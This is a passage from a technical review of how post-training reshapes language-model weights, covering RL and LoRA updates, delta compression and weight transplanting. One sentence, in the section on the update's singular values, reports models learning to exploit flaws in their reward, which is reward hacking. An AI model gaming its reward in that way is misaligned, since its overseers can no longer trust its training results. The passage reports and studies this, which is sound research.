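Rounding could explain much of this without any steering, because bf16 can record smaller changes in small weights than in large ones. Principal weights are usually large, so rounding would hide more of their changes. A row of unusually small weights would appear as a band in every run. Comparing only weights of similar size, or using the 32-bit master weights, would help distinguish rounding from steering.

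### Rotating a layer without changing its function

Zhu and colleagues then changed the weights of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base in ways that left the model's output the same. An attention head multiplies its input by the value matrix V and later by the output matrix O. Rotating the result of the first multiplication by a matrix R and undoing the rotation in the second changes both matrices but not their combined effect:

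(VR)(RᵀO) = VO

They did this in layers 20 and 25, and in layer 20 they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. After RL, they compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

The architecture and the function were the same, so the result shows that the overlap depends on the specific weight values in a layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model's geometry steers RL. But the rotation preserves the singular values of both matrices, and the curvature rotates with the weights, so in that sense the geometry is unchanged. The rotation does change the individual weights, which affects rounding. For example, rotating the pair (0.03, 0.0001) by 45 degrees gives about (0.0213, 0.0211), which no longer includes a tiny weight that could change easily in bf16.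 AdamW's updates also depend on the rotation, because it scales the step for each weight separately.

Shuffling the heads lowers the overlap even if RL changes exactly the same weights, because those weights are in different positions. The paper does not mention moving them back before the comparison.

### Training only selected weights

If RL works through non-principal weights, training only those should work almost as well as training all the weights. Zhu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by choosing which weights to train beforehand and freezing the rest. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

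| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Low-magnitude only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the combined set of non-principal and low-magnitude weights came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps. It also followed full training's KL divergence from the starting model most closely. When only the principal weights were trained, the divergence rose slowly and the scores were the lowest.

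The choice of weights seems to matter, but the advantage over a random set of the same size was only 0.9 and 1.5 points. Two of the four tests have 30 problems each, so differences this small are uncertain even after averaging many attempts. The low score for principal weights may also result from using the same learning rate for every set, since larger weights need larger steps before their bf16 values change. Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold and matched full RL by training a random 1% of the weights.

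Standard LoRA trains an added low-rank matrix that starts at zero. PiSSA, a variant, starts from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix and trains those. Zhu and colleagues compared the two in RL on a 1.5B and a 3B model at several learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear improvement over LoRA, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier. This fits the idea that large changes along the strongest directions disrupt RL, although it doesn't show that ordinary RL avoids such changes.

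### Scaling and rotation

Other researchers describe the total effect of post-training as a combination of scaling and rotation. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, studied instruction-tuned models and models trained on long reasoning from a stronger model, but not RL. They report two regularities:

- **Scaling.** Post-training multiplies nearly all the large singular values by about the same factor. In the reasoning models, the factor is higher for the attention output matrix than for the other matrices.
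- **Rotation.** The input directions and output directions of each matrix rotate in nearly the same way.

The scaling is compatible with the nearly constant singular values in *GRRR* because Qi and colleagues compared the lists of singular values by cosine similarity, which stays at 1 when every value grows by the same factor. They also saw nearly uniform scaling in the models where the singular values changed most.

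The matching rotations may be less distinctive than they appear, because almost any small update to a matrix has this effect. For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 2.00 and another by 1.98, adding 0.003 and 0.001 to its two off-diagonal entries rotates its input and output directions by about 5.7 degrees, and the two angles differ by only 0.03 degrees. Directions with similar strengths mix easily, and when they mix, the input and output directions rotate together. A large pretrained matrix has many neighbouring singular values this close.

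As a comparison, He and Cao used Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no regular scaling between it and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But those two models differ by an estimated 94% to 97%, based on Wang's figures, so the comparison doesn't show whether other small updates would produce the same regularities.

Qi and colleagues went further and tested which part of the update improves the model. They split each update into three parts:

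1. Changes in the strength of existing directions.
2. New connections between existing input and output directions.
3. Changes that use directions outside the original matrix's range, which are possible only when the matrix is not square.

They then removed the changes in strength and tested the models on mathematics. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the score by at least a point, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the changes intact. The exception was the DeepSeek-R1 distillation, whose score fell by 20.3 points. The model kept reconsidering its answers, and the average number of times it wrote "Wait" rose from 46 to 172.

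The count of 24 makes this result look stronger than it is, because in most stages the removed part held at most 1.1% of the update's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size also had little effect. Only two stages had enough change in strength for a useful comparison. In one, removing that change lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the other, the DeepSeek-R1 distillation, the change in strength was the more important part.

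*ISO* provides better evidence about RL. Zhu and colleagues restored the base model's singular values after RL while keeping the new directions, and most of the improvement remained. They also trained models with the singular values fixed from the start, and Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 47.0% in mathematics, compared with 44.8% for the best ordinary AdamW run. Training only the singular values helped much less, though that leaves very few numbers to adjust. RL can therefore work without changing the singular values, even though it doesn't especially preserve them.

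### The singular values of the update itself

The measurements so far describe the model's matrices before and after training. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) computed the singular values of the difference between the two for several RL models. In almost every matrix, the first singular value was much larger than the rest, which formed a long, nearly straight tail. The tail still accounted for most of the update's squared size.

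An update can have one dominant direction and still avoid the base model's principal directions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the dominant update directions changed smoothly during training and accounted for much of the improvement. In its own comparison, these directions drifted more between steps 20 and 80 when a model was learning to exploit flaws in its reward.

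The shape of the tail alone cannot show whether it contains anything the model learned. Ye and colleagues argue that the tail is too regular to be random noise, but the singular values of a square matrix of random numbers also decline smoothly, and almost in a straight line over most of their range.

### Attention and feed-forward weights

The changes also differ between types of matrix. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruct models, mainly from the Llama family, and found that the feed-forward weights changed more on average than the attention weights. The change was especially large in the gate matrices, which control how strongly each feed-forward unit responds. Sun and colleagues point out that this comparison does not test which changes cause the differences in behaviour. A small change in one matrix can affect behaviour more than a large change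 in another.

The pattern may not apply to every kind of post-training. In He and Cao's reasoning models, the attention output matrix had the most unusual scaling. In the RL models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, nearly all the matrices had a similar share of changed weights. But a weight counts as changed only if it crosses a threshold, so two matrices could have the same share even if the average change is much larger in one.

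### Overlapping positions and perpendicular updates

Separate RL runs change many of the same weights, but Wu and colleagues found in *Sparsity Curse* that the runs' updates are nearly perpendicular. They compared one pair of 1.5B models and one pair of 7B models, all trained with RL on mathematics. They suggest that the nearly perpendicular updates are a reason averaging RL models often works badly.

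Both findings can hold because the overlap depends only on which weights change, while the cosine also depends on whether they rise or fall. Suppose two runs change the first four of eight weights by one unit each:

- Run A: (+1, +1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- Run B: (+1, −1, +1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The two runs change the same four positions. But the products of the matching changes are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so the updates are perpendicular.

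More generally, suppose that both runs change equally many weights by the same amount. If h is the share of each run's changed weights that the other run also changed, and s is the share of those that moved the same way in both, then:

cosine = h × (2s − 1)

In the five runs that Zhu and colleagues compared, the query matrix's overlap of 0.58 corresponds to an h of about 73%. The cosine would be zero if half of the shared weights moved the same way, and only 0.07 if 55% did. One of the 1.5B models, DeepScaleR, appears in both studies, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the contrast.

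A cosine near zero also doesn't prove that two updates are unrelated. In a matrix with 16.8 million entries, two random updates typically have a cosine of about ±0.0002, so a cosine of 0.01 would be far above chance. Qi and colleagues compared SFT stages with the stages that followed them in this way. The cosines were small, but 9 of 12 differed significantly from chance. Six were negative, which means the later stage reversed a little of the rotation from SFT.

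Qi and colleagues also report that SFT and RL updates were nearly identical in size and direction when both started from the same 14B model. This result may be a mistake. They list Qwen3-14B as the starting point, but Zhu and colleagues found that 68.3% of the RL model's weights are identical to those of Qwen3-14B-Base, so the RL model almost certainly started from the base model. If Qi and colleagues subtracted the weights of Qwen3-14B instead, both differences would include the same large gap between the two Qwen models, which would make them look alike.

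*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a comparison across tasks in which RL updates were nearly perpendicular but SFT updates had large cosines, positive or negative. This is probably because RL's gradients are less consistent and so leave more random movement in the weights. Suppose two RL updates share a useful change of length 1, and each also has its own random change of length 5. Their cosine is then 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, so the two runs could have learned the same thing even though their updates are almost perpendicular.

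## How few parameters or bits are enough

Reinforcement learning can improve a model on some mathematics problems by training 13 parameters instead of billions. Nearly all the evidence for updates this small comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, and part of the gain may come from better formatting or less random answers. Long supervised fine-tuning leaves weight differences that are harder to compress. In a 2026 comparison on models trained this way, the best method used two bits per weight and lost about 6% of their performance.

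A weight difference can be small in three ways. It can have few non-zero entries, have low rank (act in few directions), or take few bits to store. A difference can be small in one of these ways and large in the others.

### LoRA and the rank-1 result

The low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096, so training adjusts 8,192 × r numbers. At rank 1 that is 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% of the number of weights in W, and at rank 32 it is 262,144, or 1.6%. The product BA normally has no zero entries, so even a rank-1 update changes every weight before rounding.

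In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues compared full training with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each setting. In RL on Llama-3.1-8B, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves math performance, which makes it harder to see what RL adds. They also found no difference between full training and LoRA at several ranks in a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base.

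To match full training, LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times as high and had to include the feed-forward matrices. Attention-only LoRA did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA with about the same number of parameters. In SFT, high-rank LoRA kept up with full training, but low-rank LoRA eventually fell behind, and it did so sooner at lower ranks. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full training, whatever the rank.

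Thinking Machines explains the difference between RL and SFT by counting bits. A reward that only marks an answer as right or wrong provides at most one bit of information per answer. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter. SFT provides roughly one bit per token, so 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each could contain 5 million bits.

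Each reward provides at most one bit per answer, and only 0.47 bits on average if the model already gets 90% of its answers right. By this argument, a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity to store the information in the rewards. The evidence that a rank-1 matrix can also produce the necessary change in behaviour has to come from the experiments.

Results from other experiments conflict. *Tina* used LoRA to train a model with 1.5 billion weights with RL and got results competitive with fully trained models from the same base. But in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that rank-1 LoRA did not improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its overall score was 40.5% before and after training, compared with 42.5% after training with rank 32 and 44.9% after full training. They concluded that RL needs a minimum number of trainable parameters.

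That conclusion is doubtful, because Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison, and the other rates they tried for LoRA were all lower. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs ten times the learning rate that suits full training. The plain average over the six tests is 36.6% for both the untrained model and rank-32 LoRA, so LoRA may have learned little at any rank. The paper also reports that rank 1 trains 0.0015% of the parameters, but the correct figure should be about 0.05%, since the number grows in proportion to the rank and rank 32 trains 1.55%.

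### Training 13 numbers

Rank 1 is the lowest possible rank, but it still leaves millions of numbers to train. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this further with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the two strongest directions of the original matrix and their singular values. The P matrices are small tables of fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and several weight matrices can share them. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven large matrices each, so one number per matrix makes 196 parameters. If up to 16 matrices share each number, only 13 parameters are needed. They take up 26 bytes in bf16, and anyone with the base model and the same random tables can rebuild the whole update from them.

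Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with both RL and SFT, and chose the best of seven learning rates for each update size:

| Numbers trained | Score after RL | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of the example answers, including details that don't matter to the solution, while the reward in RL depends only on the result. But the SFT answers may also have been less probable under the model than its own answers. SFT on the model's own correct answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

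They also trained three models with RL on harder mathematics problems. The scores are averages over six tests.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | One number per matrix | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | not reported | 43.7% | 59.5% |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7B instruct model about two-thirds of the gain from full training, while training 16 gave the 3B model less than a third. This fits the paper's finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters. The mathematics model doesn't follow this pattern, since training one parameter per matrix gave it only 29% of the full gain.

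The scores for untrained and fully trained models in this table come from an earlier study, so they are uncertain baselines. That study gives the untrained 7B instruct model a GSM8K score of 88.2%, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 parameters improved the score by 3.6 points instead of 15. The two evaluations probably used different prompts or grading rules, and much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format.

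TinyLoRA can change a matrix only along its strongest directions, which one theory says RL avoids, yet it still works. This shows that RL can learn in those directions, though it doesn't show where unrestricted RL makes its changes. PiSSA, which trains far more parameters, scored only 0.2% in Yin and colleagues' comparison.

An update of 26 bytes can't contain the answers to 7,500 training problems, or much new mathematics. Nearly everything the trained model uses must already be in the base weights or the fixed parts of the method. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

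The small size also makes it possible to prove something about performance on new problems, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does with TinyLoRA. In the simplest version of such a proof, an update of b bits is one of at most 2ᵇ possible updates. If training uses n problems drawn at random, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on new problems is below the training accuracy by at most:

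√((b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. For an update that stores 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, it gives more than 100 points, which is too large to be informative.

### Other models and other tasks

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Training four parameters with RL raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, by 6.9 points on a 500-problem MATH test. Training 256 parameters raised it by 16.9 points, and training an 81-million-parameter LoRA raised it by 28.5. But Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B improved by at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters.

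The models that improved could already solve many of the problems. Early in training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of its training problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 46%, while the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models solved only 1% to 3%. A group of answers that all receive the same reward provides no training signal in GRPO, and at least 90% of the groups for those three models were of this kind. Their failure to improve may come from a lack of useful rewards as much as from the size of the update.

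Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which doesn't compute gradients. It tries different values, measures how many problems the model solves with each, and uses the results to choose the next values. It did no better than GRPO on the three weak models, although their low success rates gave the search little information. On Qwen2.5-7B, it found four numbers that raised the MATH score by 10.3 points.

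Most of the 10.3-point gain depended on picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. When the model always picked the likeliest token, numbers found in the same way raised the score by only 2.2 points and slightly lowered it on GSM8K. The update therefore seems mainly to have made the model's choices less random. That can't fully explain the gains in every model, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 11 points on GSM8K even when it always picked the likeliest token.

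Llama models can also learn from small updates, but Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama needs about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance. In their experiments, a Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 trained parameters, and fewer than five barely helped. One possible reason Llama needs more is that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining.

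Outside mathematics, the smallest successful updates are much larger, and they come from SFT. Erol and colleagues froze most of the matrices in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and trained only 1% to 2% of the parameters, though 1% of 8 billion is still 80 million. The results were competitive with full training on question answering and sentiment analysis, and better than LoRA in seven of nine comparisons. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) trained 65,537 numbers at a single layer of Qwen3-8B for a task with short synthetic programs. These results leave open whether a few dozen numbers could teach a model to follow instructions or write better prose.

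### Dropping most of the weight difference

Another way to find out how much of the change is necessary is to train a model normally and then compress the difference between its new and old weights. In *Language Models are Super Mario* (2024), Le Yu and colleagues introduced DARE, which sets a random share p of the entries in this difference to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. They reported that DARE could drop 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the entries in supervised fine-tuned models with little loss of performance.

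Rescaling keeps the average right. An entry d becomes d/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is:

(1 − p) × d/(1 − p) + p × 0 = d

If four weights have each risen by 0.0002 and DARE drops three of those increases, it scales the fourth up to 0.0008, so the total change stays the same.

The individual entries are still badly wrong. The expected squared error of an entry is d² × p/(1 − p), so for a whole matrix:

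size of the error ≈ √(p/(1 − p)) × ‖D‖

If p is 90%, the error is three times as large as the weight difference, and if p is 99%, it is about ten times as large. The model can tolerate this because each output adds up thousands of terms, so the random errors mostly cancel. For example, if 4,096 changes of one unit each push an output in the same direction, they add up to 4,096 units, while the random errors at p = 90% leave about 192 units, or 5% of that total.

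The formula also implies that DARE should fail when the difference is large. If the difference is 0.6% as large as the base weights, dropping 90% of it adds random noise of 1.8%. If the difference is 15.6%, as Wang reports for Llama-3.2-1B, the noise is 47%, which would probably ruin the model.

### One bit per weight

BitDelta, another method from 2024, keeps every entry but stores only its sign. It replaces the weight difference D with:

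α × sign(D)

The scale α is one number per matrix, and the best starting value is the average absolute value of the entries. BitDelta then adjusts the scales by training the compressed model to imitate the original. Since each weight needs one bit instead of 16, the file is 16 times smaller.

If the entries of D follow a bell curve, the one-bit version has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with D, and the error is 60% as large as D. To reach the same file size, DARE would have to drop 15 of every 16 entries, which makes the error 3.9 times as large as D. Storing a rough value for every weight is therefore much more accurate than storing precise values for a few random ones.

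BitDelta lost almost no performance in its original tests, but it does much worse on models with long supervised training. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, found that the average entry of the weight difference was 0.002 to 0.004 in recent models, but mostly below 0.0008 in the models from the original tests. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics data, the average entry grew from 0.0005 with 100,000 examples to 0.0021 with 14 million, and all the existing methods lost more performance as it grew.

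D-QRELO starts with the same one-bit approximation and then corrects its largest errors:

1. Store the sign of every entry and one scale per matrix.
2. Subtract this approximation from the true difference to get the remaining error.
3. Store the strongest directions of that error as a low-rank matrix.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 128 directions take up as much space as the signs, which brings the total to two bits per weight. The table compares the methods on OpenMath2, a mathematics model, and on a Qwen3-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested on the 2024 AIME competition. The last column shows the average loss over 12 tests on five models.

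| Stored difference | Bits per weight | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 5.5% | 2.6% | 7.8% | – |
| BitDelta | 1 | 39.2% | 21.2% | 8.1% | 56.1% |
| Low-rank only | 2 | 69.8% | 33.8% | 21.5% | 35.6% |
| Delta-CoMe | 2 | 80.5% | 50.4% | 37.8% | 14.0% |
| D-QRELO | 2 | 84.8% | 57.4% | 42.3% | 6.2% |
| Complete | 16 | 88.9% | 61.2% | 45.6% | 0% |

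According to *Skill Weaving* (2026), Delta-CoMe splits the weight difference into its singular directions and uses more bits for the stronger ones. Random dropping, the core of DARE, did worst at the same file size, with an average loss of 86.1%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BitDelta, which had half as many bits as the others. Its scores also match those the paper reports elsewhere for plain one-bit rounding, so Li and colleagues apparently left out the step that trains the scales. Still, with one bit per weight, the distilled model did barely better than the base model on AIME, so nearly all of its gain on that test depended on finer detail in the weight changes.

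*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) reports much stronger compression with a method called UltraDelta. For a 7B model, the method dropped 95% of the entries in the weight difference and stored the rest in four bits each, which cut the storage needed for the difference by a factor of 80. The compressed model's average score was 45.6, compared with 45.4 for the original. For a 13B model, the method dropped 97% of the entries and cut storage by a factor of 133.

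These ratios count only the stored values. Storing 5% of the entries at four bits each takes 0.2 bits per weight, but recording which 5% were kept takes at least another 0.29. If the file has to include the positions, the ratio falls from 80 to about 33. A method that chooses the entries at random can avoid this by storing the random seed instead of the positions.

All these methods are approximate. *ULPack* (2026) reproduces every bit, but it needed 66% of the original size to store the weight difference of a fine-tuned GPT-2. Most of the bits in a weight difference are therefore hard to predict, even if the model performs just as well without them.

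### Why low rank, sparsity and few bits differ

The table applies the methods to one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The ranks are typical values.

| Weight difference | Entries changed | Rank | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFT | Nearly all | Full | 34 MB |
| DARE, 90% dropped | 10% | Full | 3.4 MB |
| BitDelta | All | Full | 2.1 MB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | All | 1 | 16 KB |
| TinyLoRA, 13 numbers | All | At most 2 | 26 bytes for the whole model |

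The best way to store the changes depends on how the model was trained. If RL leaves 80% of the stored weights unchanged, it makes sense to store only the changed entries, as PULSESync does. The one-bit formula from Li and colleagues would work badly here because it treats a change of zero as negative, so it would lower every unchanged weight by α.

Storing a weight difference as low-rank factors often saves no space. Wang tested this on 88 layers from three Qwen2.5 models, adding directions until the error was at most 5% of the difference. For a square matrix, the factors save space only if they contain fewer than half of the directions. In 87 of the 88 layers, the factors took more space than the full layer, about 1.2 times as much on average. In the 7B model, storing every direction would take only about 1.28 times as much, so the factors must have included about 94% of them.

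Rounding accounts for part of this result. Storing weights in bf16 adds a random error of roughly 0.15% of their size, which is about a tenth of the 1.5% change in Qwen2.5-7B. That error is spread over all directions, so low-rank factors could not reproduce the change to within 5% even if everything the model had learned were low-rank. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose weights changed by 4.5%, the rounding error is only about 3% of the change. The factors still took more space than the full layers, so the changes in that model do extend over many directions.

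Wang points out that a low-rank version could still perform well, because many of the directions may not matter for behaviour. Li and colleagues' comparison only partly supports this, since the low-rank method had an average loss of 35.6% at an eighth of the full size. LoRA does much better at far lower ranks because it is trained within the rank limit, whereas compression starts from a solution found without that limit.

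## Mixing, transplanting and reading the weight difference

Researchers can scale a weight difference, add it to another model or train a model to describe it. A post-training difference transfers well between closely related base models and carries over most of the instruction following. Merging models trained with reinforcement learning usually lowers their scores. Tools that describe a weight difference in words work best on changes like those in their own training data.

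### Task arithmetic

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022. They scaled the weight difference, or task vector, and added it to the base model:

new model = base + α × (fine-tuned − base)

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Adding the weight differences of several models to their shared base can combine their skills. This assumes that the effects of the changes roughly add up, which isn't guaranteed in a neural network.

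### Blending a base model with its instruct model

Wang tested what lies between a base model and its instruct model. One layer at a time, Wang replaced the instruct weights with a blend:

layer = α × base + (1 − α) × instruct

The other layers kept their instruct weights. Wang measured the loss at 11 values of α from 0 to 1, using 24 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss, in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Wang then blended all the layers at once. The table shows the largest rise in loss above that of the post-trained or specialized model.

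| Model blended with its base | One layer at a time | All layers together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |

In the first four models, no blend predicts text noticeably worse than the instruct model. When all layers are blended, the loss falls steadily as the weights move from instruct to base, ending 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. This is expected, because base models are trained to continue this kind of text. The test doesn't show at which blend a model stops behaving like an assistant.

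For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss is highest at the base end of the path, at 5.91 nats compared with 3.22 for the instruct model. This is strange, because the real base model should predict Wikipedia articles about as well as the instruct model does. The rise of 2.7 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls to about a fifteenth of its value under the instruct model. Replacing only the last layer has the same effect, while replacing the layers between the first and last barely changes the loss.

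Wang describes blending only the layers, so the embedding, final normalization and output head apparently kept their instruct weights, and the path probably doesn't end at the real base model. If so, the result shows that the base model's last layer works badly with the instruct model's output weights, not that a region of high loss separates the two complete models.

The same problem affects the Coder and Math results, which Wang takes as evidence that continued pretraining moves a model out of the low-loss region connected to its base. Some of the rise in loss may come from combining the base layers with another model's embedding and output head. But for 27 of Coder's 28 layers, replacing that layer alone raises the loss by more than 0.1 nats, so Coder's layers also fit poorly with those of the base. Blending every weight would be a fairer test because both endpoints would be complete models.

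### Replacing instruct layers with base layers

Wang also used the similarity between paired models to save memory. A program called LinkerLLM keeps the base model on a graphics card and loads the instruct model alongside it. Where two corresponding layers are similar enough, the instruct model uses the base model's copy instead of its own. The instruct model keeps its own embedding, final normalization and output head. Running both models this way takes 18% to 48% less memory than loading them separately.

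Wang checked the quality by replacing layers in the instruct models and running four multiple-choice tests. The table shows the results of two, MMLU (school and university subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Instruct model | Layers replaced | Memory saved | MMLU before and after | ARC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 of 32 | 48% | 61.1%, 61.5% | 59.3%, 51.7% |
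| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 36 | 45% | 65.5%, 65.0% | 48.1%, 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 of 28 | 43% | 72.9%, 74.1% | 51.0%, 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 43% | 67.7%, 65.0% | 51.7%, 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 of 24 | 36% | 45.8%, 46.7% | 33.9%, 32.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 of 26 | 18% | 56.9%, 51.7% | 50.9%, 50.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 of 16 | 14% | 48.3%, 39.9% | 37.8%, 36.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 28 | 7% | 62.3%, 61.0% | 46.1%, 46.9% |

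Most scores barely change, but the quality tests on the two Llama 3.2 models replaced only 6 and 5 layers. The memory savings Wang reports for these models, 32% and 44%, require replacing 13 and 28. Even with fewer layers replaced, the 1B model lost more than eight points on MMLU.

The scores also don't show that the models still follow instructions. In the first five rows, Wang replaced every layer, leaving essentially the base model with the instruct model's embedding and output weights. It scored well because base models already do well on these tests. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.0% on MMLU as a base model and 69.4% as an instruct model. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, the base model scores 32.3% and the instruct model 71.5%. Wang did not run IFEval on the mixed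 models.

In a small test of free writing, described in an appendix, Wang replaced all the layers in two instruct models and compared their answers to 12 prompts with the original models' answers, using BLEU and ROUGE-L. Both measure overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.50 on BLEU and 0.42 on ROUGE-L, and Mistral-7B scored 0.44 and 0.23. The answers were coherent and factually correct, but Mistral continued the prompts like a base model instead of responding to them as instructions. So at least in Mistral, the replacement removed some of what post-training had added.

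### Adding an old difference to a new base model

When a developer releases a new base model, it normally has to repeat the post-training. Cao and colleagues tested whether it could reuse the old weight difference instead. Their method, ParamΔ, needs no training:

new instruct = new base + (old instruct − old base)

Before Cao and colleagues, a 2023 method called Chat Vector added the weight changes from Llama 2's chat training to a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese. In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues added the weight changes from Llama 3's post-training to the Llama 3.1 base model. The table shows results for the 8B models. HumanEval tests programming, and API-Bank tests the use of software tools.

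| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 Instruct | ParamΔ | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.0% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| IFEval | 32.3% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| HumanEval | 27.4% | 62.2% | 64.6% | 69.5% |
| GSM8K | 50.0% | 81.4% | 78.5% | 84.2% |
| MATH | 11.3% | 27.6% | 28.9% | 49.7% |
| API-Bank | 24.8% | 48.9% | 51.9% | 82.1% |

The transplant more than doubled the new base model's IFEval score, bringing it slightly above the official instruct model's. Adding the weight difference can therefore transfer instruction following to a base model that never had that training.

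The 70B transplanted model and the older Llama 3 Instruct both reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score, a result Cao and colleagues emphasize for the transplanted model. Over the 12 tests, the transplanted model averaged 75.9% and the older instruct model 76.2%. At 8B, the transplanted model was about one point ahead. On these tests, a user would have gained little by switching from the old instruct model to the transplanted one. The method is more useful when the new base model has learned something the old one lacked, such as another language.

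ParamΔ can't supply skills that only the newer post-training taught. Its 8B model scores about 21 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct on MATH and 30 points below it on API-Bank, where its score is close to Llama 3 Instruct's.

Like subtraction, ParamΔ only makes sense if the two base models have the same architecture and their hidden units are in the same order, so it would fail between models trained separately. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 probably meet both conditions, since their weights are more alike than those of unrelated models.

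The method can also transfer a specialization. Cao and colleagues took the weight difference between Llama 3 and a medical model built on it, then added that difference to the Llama 3.1 base. The resulting model performed about as well as the original medical model on medical tests and better on general ones.

### Training the base and grafting the change

Shadow-FT, the method that Wu and colleagues built on the similarity of paired models, addresses a different problem. Further fine-tuning of an instruct model often makes it worse. They therefore fine-tune the base model and add only the resulting change to the instruct model:

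new instruct = instruct + (tuned base − base)

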